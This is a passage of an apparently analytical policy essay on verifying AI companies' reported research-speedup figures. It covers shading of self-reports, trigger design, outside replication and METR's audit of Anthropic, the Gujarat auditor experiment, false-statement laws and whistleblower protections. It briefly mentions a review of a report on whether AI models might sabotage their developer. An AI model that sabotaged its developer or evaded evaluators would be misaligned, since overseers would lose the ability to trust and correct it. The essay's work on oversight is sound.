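A simple case shows why. Let the weight be β, and suppose that companies' true multiples and their ability to shade vary independently and by the same amount. The amount of shading is proportional to β, and the regulator then multiplies it by β again, so shading contributes β² to the error in the regulator's assessment. Giving the reports too little weight contributes 1 − β. The average squared error is

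(1 − β)² + β⁴

This is 1 when β is 1, which is no better than ignoring the reports. It is about 0.32 at 0.68, the weight where the two sides would settle, and reaches its minimum of about 0.29 at 0.59. The gain from committing is modest in this case, and most of the improvement comes from expecting manipulation.

A trigger, however, requires a yes-or-no answer. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study pass-or-fail tests that someone can cheat on at a cost, such as an emissions test on a car whose software cleans the exhaust only during testing. They find that the best test has a stricter pass mark than the standard that matters.

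The earlier idea of setting the trigger at 1.8 to catch companies at 2 works like this. Suppose that crossing the trigger costs a company $10 million and that lowering its reported speedup costs $5 million per 0.1. A company at 2 would have to spend $10 million to get under the trigger, so it gains nothing by under-reporting. A company at 1.9 would spend only $5 million to become exempt. The right companies end up exempt, but only because some of them misreport, which is an odd thing for a regulator to rely on.

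If cheating is cheaper, a stricter line isn't enough. Suppose each 0.1 costs only $500,000, and the strictest possible line is 1, which means no speedup. A company at 2 could cheat its way down to 1 for $5 million. The model's solution is to give that company a 50% chance of exemption even if it tells the truth. Cheating would then raise its chance from 50% to 100%, which is worth exactly the $5 million that cheating would cost. A company at 2.5 would get a 25% chance, and a company at 3 would get none.

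A government is unlikely to exempt AI companies by lottery, but it could achieve much the same effect by imposing half of the duties at a speedup of 2, three-quarters at 2.5 and all of them at 3. This is another argument for grading the duties. In the model, if cheating has no downside for companies, no pass mark or lottery makes the test informative, so the regulator has to be able to detect cheating.

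### Using several indicators

A regulator could rely less on the speedup multiple by collecting other evidence of how much AI is doing. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators and argue that they are most useful in combination because each has different weaknesses. Several of these indicators come from ordinary company records, including the number of AI researchers, the share of research spending that goes to computing power, and the share of computing power used to run AI models internally.

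None of these indicators measures the pace of progress, and each can change for unrelated reasons. For example, a company may hire fewer researchers because it is short of money. But the indicators can give the regulator a reason to question a reported multiple, such as when a company reports a steady 1.5 while its internal use of AI triples and its researchers spend most of their day checking AI's work.

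Chan and colleagues warn that some indicators could be misreported, because researchers might protect their reputations by understating AI's role in important decisions, and companies might leave out weak test results. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive indicators, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets but prevent outsiders from checking an individual company's figures.

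The regulator also has to decide in advance how to combine the evidence. Suppose it has three independent estimates of the multiple, each with a standard error of 0.3.

| Estimates that have to reach 2 | Missed crossings if the true multiple is 2.1 | False alarms if the true multiple is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 75% | 5% |
| At least two | 31% | 31% |
| Any one | 5% | 75% |

A single estimate would be wrong 37% of the time in either case, so requiring two out of three is a small improvement. The rule also makes shading harder for a company whose three estimates all reach 2, because it has to lower two of them to fall below the threshold. If only two reach 2, lowering one is enough. But if the company can decide afterwards which indicators matter most, having several gives it more results to choose from.

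### When a fixed method goes out of date

The tests in a capability index can become too easy within a year or two. According to Chan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Researchers also find mistakes in their tests. In 2026 METR updated its measure of how long a task AI can complete, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, says that METR's estimates of the rate of progress rose a lot. A company whose plan specified the old version would have had to keep using tasks that METR had rejected.

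Defenders of flexible policies object more broadly to committing in advance. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026, argues that binding commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. When staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. For example, according to the essay, Anthropic's earlier security standard led the company to concentrate on preventing model theft, perhaps at the expense of more ordinary security work.

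The same essay contains unusually direct evidence that heavy consequences affect how a company assesses itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if a model crossed the highest research threshold. The author describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". They don't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but they expect honesty to be easier now that the consequences are lighter. This is a personal account from someone defending a change they had pushed for, but it comes from inside the process, and admitting to such pressure doesn't flatter the company.

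Critics of the rewrite reply that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, which the essay accepts as a fair but limited point. The two sides disagree mainly about commitments to act, such as a promise to pause. A company could pre-register how it measures its speedup and still keep its response flexible. The lighter consequences the essay argues for would make a fixed method easier to accept, because an unlucky result would do less damage.

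A plan can also include rules for replacing its index. It could require a new index once the best models score above 90% on half of the benchmarks. The regulator would choose the new tests before the company's models had taken them, and the company would report both the old and new indices for a year. If either multiple reached 2 during that year, the company would have crossed the regulatory threshold. Counting either multiple makes a false alarm more likely, but it prevents the company from escaping a high multiple by asking for a new index.

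Converting the old baseline to the new scale also requires the overlap. Suppose the baseline pace was 15 points a year on the old index. During the overlap, the company's models gain 24 points on the old index and 36 on the new one, so each old point is worth 1.5 new ones. The baseline becomes 22.5 points a year on the new index, and a later gain of 45 points a year gives a multiple of 2.

This conversion goes wrong if the old tests are already too easy. If the models would have gained 30 points on an old index with enough hard questions, each old point should have been worth only 1.2 new points, which would make the baseline 18 and the multiple 2.5. Starting the overlap late therefore lowers every multiple the company reports afterwards, so the overlap has to begin while the old index can still measure the best models properly.

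A company should always be free to declare that it has crossed the threshold before its measurements show it, as Anthropic did in November based on expected progress. It would need to follow the plan only to claim that it was still below the threshold.

Fixing the method in advance leaves some problems unsolved. If a new index measures month-long research projects and every model from 2024 scores zero, the regulator has no earlier pace to compare with. Companies can also see from a fixed, public index which skills to neglect if they want to look slower. The regulator could keep some tests secret, but that would make the result harder for outsiders to check.

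Attribution remains the weakest part of any plan. A regulator can choose a formula for AI's share of the acceleration and apply it to every company, which stops companies from picking a convenient share each year. But if the formula attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI when the true share is 90%, every report will be too low, and following the plan faithfully won't reveal the error.

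## Outside replication, audits and penalties for false reports

A company can file a detailed measurement plan and then depart from it without saying so, or leave its best model out of the data. Outsiders can check a reported speedup by reanalysing the company's data, taking new measurements, or comparing the report with evidence the company doesn't control, and each check catches different kinds of distortion.

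### What each check can catch

Reanalysis starts from the company's own test scores, dates and survey answers, and can expose wrong arithmetic and steps the company did not mention. METR found such a step in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which had counted a missing survey answer as negative.

An evaluator who only repeats the company's calculation will reproduce any bias in it. Reanalysis is more useful if the evaluator can also try other baselines, breakpoints and sets of models, to learn whether a reported figure of 1.8 is typical or the lowest of twenty results. But an evaluator cannot reanalyse data that the company never collected or didn't hand over. For example, the evaluator may be able to tell from the questionnaire that a survey question was leading, but not how respondents would have answered a neutral one.

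To find those answers, the evaluator has to measure again, by surveying a new random sample of staff or testing the models on new tasks. If the company has kept its 2024 models, the evaluator can get a new baseline by running them on the new tasks too, but it can't go back and survey the 2024 staff. New measurements also don't help if the problem is the definition. If the company chose an unusually fast period as its baseline, new tasks will give a low multiple, just as the old ones did.

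Public evidence is harder for a company to influence. In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for signs of acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. No single AI company can edit these records, but they reflect what many people do with released models, so they might be enough to tell a speedup of 1.2 from one of 3 but not 1.9 from 2.1. Kwa's estimate of labour uplift is more specific to Anthropic but less independent, because it starts from a count of merged code that Anthropic chose to publish and could stop publishing.

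| How the company got a low number | Reanalysis of its data | New measurement | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It altered test scores | Catches it if the original records survive | Catches it | Catches only large changes |
| It picked a convenient baseline | Catches it if the evaluator tries others | Misses it if the evaluator keeps the same one | Catches only large effects |
| It picked convenient tasks or questions | Can reveal the choice but not always its effect | Catches it | Catches only large effects |
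| It left out its best internal model | Misses it unless other records mention the model | Misses it unless the evaluator gets the model | Usually misses it |
| It gave AI too little credit | Shows how much depends on the assumption | Misses it | Misses it |
| It neglected the skills in the index | Misses it | Catches it if the new tasks cover other skills | May catch it |

Even a well-run replication will rarely prove that a company deliberately understated its number. Suppose the true multiple is 2.1 and the company reports the lowest of five independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.3. An evaluator who makes one new estimate of the same quality will get a figure about 0.35 higher on average. But two honest estimates would often differ by that much, since the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.42. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest company,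 it will detect the understatement only about 17% of the time. Averaging the differences over four reports would raise this to about 50%, and over eight reports to almost 80%.

The regulator can apply the trigger to the evaluator's estimate of 2.1 without proving anything about the company's estimate of 1.75. Averaging the two would be a mistake in this example, because the result is about 1.93 and the company would still escape a trigger at 2.

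### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks and about 15 interviews, is the most detailed outside check of a company's research speedup so far. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work in total. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies measure model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

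METR called the access unprecedented, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The access included measurements from different stages of model training, the computing power used in each, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of its speedup and forecasts for a future model. METR could also see when each model became available to most employees. Brinsa considers these dates among the most useful information in the assessment, because they place models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

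This was mainly a reanalysis. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so the newest test scores came from Anthropic. METR could question the people who produced the scores and compare the results with other records, but it did not rerun the tests. There is no sign that the scores were wrong. A regulator who wanted to be sure could ask an evaluator to rerun a random sample of the tests.

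METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic withdrew this part of the assessment before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would not have measured the speedup, but its withdrawal shows that a company can narrow an assessment after it begins, and that readers may learn of this only if the evaluator is free to tell them.

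Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping rivals speed up. They covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the subjects it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

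*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains more broadly that some safety information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This lets the public benefit from evidence it can't see, but a second team can't check METR's reasoning unless Anthropic gives that team access too.

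The redactions had been much smaller a year earlier. METR compared Anthropic's full report with the planned public version for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It assessed how much was redacted, why, how commercial interests were balanced against public ones, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. It found the redactions reasonable. The 2025 report was about whether AI models might sabotage their developer, and a rival would learn less of use from that than from a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research. An evaluator could still assess a speedup report's redactions on the same four points and publish its judgements.

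Counting redactions can also give a misleading impression of openness, since a vague report with none may tell readers less than a detailed report with many. Anthropic's February 2026 report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the company had not made public, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out.

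METR said in 2025 that its practices at the time "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". For its sabotage review, METR had relied on documents, interviews and written answers from Anthropic, and on an assurance checklist in which the company confirmed assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. These methods work well when a company is honest but mistaken, but a company that wanted to mislead METR could have answered every question truthfully without mentioning a document METR didn't know to ask for.

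On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. This makes it harder to withhold an analysis, because someone who can search a company's files may find one that nobody offered to show them. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

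### Evaluators who need the company's consent

METR is funded by donations. It has accepted no funding from leading AI companies and refuses donations from their employees. But it depends on these companies for access and cannot assess their internal research without permission.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that this dependence affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its non-public information. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

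Letting companies leave an assessment silently can bias the published results even if every published result is accurate. Suppose half of the companies that begin an assessment have a true multiple above 2, and half of those leave when they learn the result. Only a third of the published assessments will then show a multiple above 2, which understates the industry's speedup. An evaluator could prevent this by announcing each assessment when it begins.

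In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably treat many such ties as conflicts of interest.

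METR disclosed another conflict of interest in its speedup assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

METR nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including that the company may already have crossed its own threshold in July. This is good evidence that METR was independent in that case, but another evaluator might behave differently under the same terms. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a company could choose an overly friendly evaluator and few people would notice. Cotra accepts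 that some redactions are unavoidable. She also thinks companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify cleanly. This is a further reason for a regulator to define the speedup multiple before asking anyone to audit it.

### Confidential reports to government

Protecting trade secrets is usually a weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator than from competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting. If those reports included a company's full speedup analysis, government staff or evaluators they appoint could repeat it without revealing the company's research methods to rivals.

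California already has a limited system of this kind. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule and are exempt from public-records requests. The Act doesn't require developers to report a speedup multiple, and outsiders couldn't replicate one from a summary. When a company redacts its public safety documents to protect trade secrets, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those secrets allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later read what it removed.

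Congress could also get confidential evidence by subpoena. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that it subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, but it would give legislators one set of documents at one time, and they would need experts to interpret them.

The main drawback of confidentiality is that the public must trust the regulator as well as the company. Supervisors in Germany had access to banks' risk models, and the banks still reported less risk than their loans later turned out to carry. A government office with few AI specialists could unknowingly accept a method that favours the company, and outsiders could not correct the mistake. The office could reduce this risk by giving the same data to two evaluators working separately and publishing both speedup multiples, even if the data remain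 secret.

Companies will share less if they expect leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A government office would need similar rules, and probably stronger protection against spies, because it would hold the secrets of every leading company.

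### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many of them had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the next contract.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

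In the new system, the regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory controlled neither the choice nor the payment. Soon after the audits, independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

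The researchers also used back-checks in the ordinary system. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particle pollution, but the back-checks showed that the true share was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, the same bunching seen in Chinese pollution data and French headcounts.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully in the new one, where the regulator assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore can't be explained just by the new system attracting more honest people.

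The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the factories that had polluted most. Those factories had the strongest reason to change because the regulator reserved its toughest penalties for extreme violations. More accurate reports would not have reduced emissions if the regulator had never acted on them.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The results also come from one state, where ordinary audits were very unreliable, so a system that began with mostly honest auditors would gain less.

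### Which parts could work for AI companies

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Governments could collect a fee from each leading AI company and pay evaluators from a common fund. This would change little for METR, because AI companies don't pay it now, but it would matter for commercial evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and has had early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

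Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. If there were three qualified teams and four companies, a regulator could still draw lots each year, and no team would lose work because it had annoyed a company. But there might be no replacement for a team with a conflict of interest, and rotating the teams would expose each company's secrets to more people. Evaluators also need skills that most auditors don't have, and an unqualified team's findings would have little value even if the team were independent. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

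Back-checks would work well for the factual parts of a speedup report. A second team could rerun a random 20% of the model tests, ask some of the surveyed staff the same questions again, and check the date each model entered internal use against computer logs. The first evaluator would know that any result might be checked, which could make the other 80% of the tests more reliable too.

The Gujarat engineers could measure smoke from the same chimney, but nobody can go back and measure how fast a company would have progressed without AI. If two teams disagree about whether AI caused 80% or 90% of an acceleration, neither can show that the other is wrong. A bonus for accuracy would therefore make sense for test scores but not for attribution, where it would reward evaluators for agreeing with each other. They could agree by adopting the same mistaken assumption.

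The biggest difference is that the Gujarat factories had to accept audits, whereas an AI company can currently refuse an evaluator, decline its requests or end the arrangement. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their authority from the law, and a bank cannot send them away because it dislikes their findings.

Some members of Congress want to give the government similar powers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals that have not become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety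 standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to bank supervision because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those powers would solve the problem of consent, but they would give companies a much stronger reason to report slow growth. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, a long time if research is accelerating.

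A weaker proposal has also circulated. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that a bill Anthropic had shared in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence. Licensing could exclude unqualified or overly friendly evaluators, but it could also keep out capable newcomers when there are already too few evaluators.

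### Laws against false statements

Audits make false reports more likely to be discovered, and penalties set the consequences. SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. If a framework contains a speedup threshold, a false claim to be below it could break this second rule.

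A violation can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only California's attorney general can seek. The prohibition does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Without this exception, a company might be penalized for any honest estimate that turned out to be wrong. But the exception also protects much shading, because shading uses methods that experts consider reasonable and that the people involved may sincerely believe in.

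New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also prohibits materially false or misleading statements. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These amounts are small compared with what a company might save by staying below a strict trigger. In the earlier example, crossing the trigger cost a company $10 million. If it had a 10% chance of paying a $1 million penalty for a false report, the expected penalty would be only $100,000. At the same 10% chance, the penalty alone would have to exceed $100 million to deter the company. A public finding of dishonesty could damage the company far more than the fine, but someone would first have to prove the case.

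US securities law can impose much larger losses, because investors can sue. Someone who buys shares in a public offering can hold the company liable for a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving intent to deceive. For most other statements to investors, the main anti-fraud rule requires proof of intent or, in most courts, at least recklessness. It also covers half-truths, statements that mislead because they leave out an important fact.

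A speedup estimate is partly an opinion, and the Supreme Court set out how the law treats opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). A sincere opinion is not false just because it proves wrong. It can still be misleading if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Suppose a company tells investors "we believe AI has not doubled our pace of progress" after four of its five analyses produced a multiple above 2. The belief might be sincere, but an investor could reasonably expect to hear about those four results.

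This is the closest existing law comes to prohibiting shading, but it protects investors, not the public. An investor who sues normally has to show a financial loss. Investors may like a high speedup multiple, so a company that reports 1.8 instead of 2.1 may make its shares look less attractive. Investors would have a stronger case if the company had hidden a multiple that was about to trigger a costly pause.

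### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees are often the only people who know which analyses a company ran and why it chose one of them. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

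The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who saw a colleague discard an inconvenient estimate might not qualify. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, though New York's general labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Under federal securities law, someone whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the regulator. None of these laws clearly protects an employee whose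 only complaint is that the company chose the lowest of several reasonable numbers.

Contact between employees and evaluators led to a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

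The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Companies need to protect sensitive information, and employees who work with an evaluator are not entitled to share everything. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI was right. Evaluators rely on employees to volunteer awkward results, and employees are less likely to do that if they don't know which disclosures could get them fired.

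Before an assessment, the company and the evaluator would both benefit from agreeing in writing on what information staff may share freely and what needs approval. They could also name someone outside the research team to settle doubtful cases within a day. The evaluator could also interview staff without managers present. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. A regulator could require companies to answer that question with every speedup report.

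### Why selective methods are hard to punish

Proving that a company altered a test score is fairly simple, because an investigator can compare the published score with the original. To prove shading, the investigator has to show that the company would have used a different method if the result had been on the other side of the threshold. The company can call experts who think its method was the best available, and they may be right. Unless someone wrote down that they chose the method to avoid the trigger, the evidence may support an innocent explanation just as well.

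A stricter law would not remove this difficulty. If a regulator punished every estimate that later looked too low, companies would avoid giving precise numbers or declare thresholds met long before they were. The regulator would also be punishing honest errors, which are common when good analysts can get a speedup of 1.4 or 1.9 from similar data.

A better approach is to ask companies for facts that they can't shade so easily. With each report, a senior executive could sign a statement that the company had:

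- disclosed every estimate of its overall speedup that staff made during the year
- given the evaluator the scores of every model that met the agreed definition
- recorded every change it made to the analysis after seeing a result

A company that reported the lowest of five estimates would then have to reveal the other four or sign a false statement. The investigator would no longer need to guess what the company would have done with a different result, because an old email or server file could prove that an unreported estimate existed. Under a similar rule, the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies already have to certify financial reports personally, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

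METR's assurance checklist is a small-scale version of this idea, although METR could not publish Anthropic's answers or penalise false ones. Signed statements would also make it harder to ignore a plan filed in advance, as researchers did in most of the medical trials in the COMPare study.

The rule would need to define "estimate" carefully. Researchers often try out a calculation in a few minutes and abandon it because of an obvious mistake, and a rule that covered every such attempt would give the regulator too many useless numbers. If the rule covered only finished analyses, a team could stop work on any analysis that was heading above 2. The regulator could cover any result that staff had shared with a manager, but some teams might then keep awkward results to themselves or run fewer analyses. To prevent that, the filed plan could require the company to complete a minimum set of analyses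 and report the results, whatever they were.
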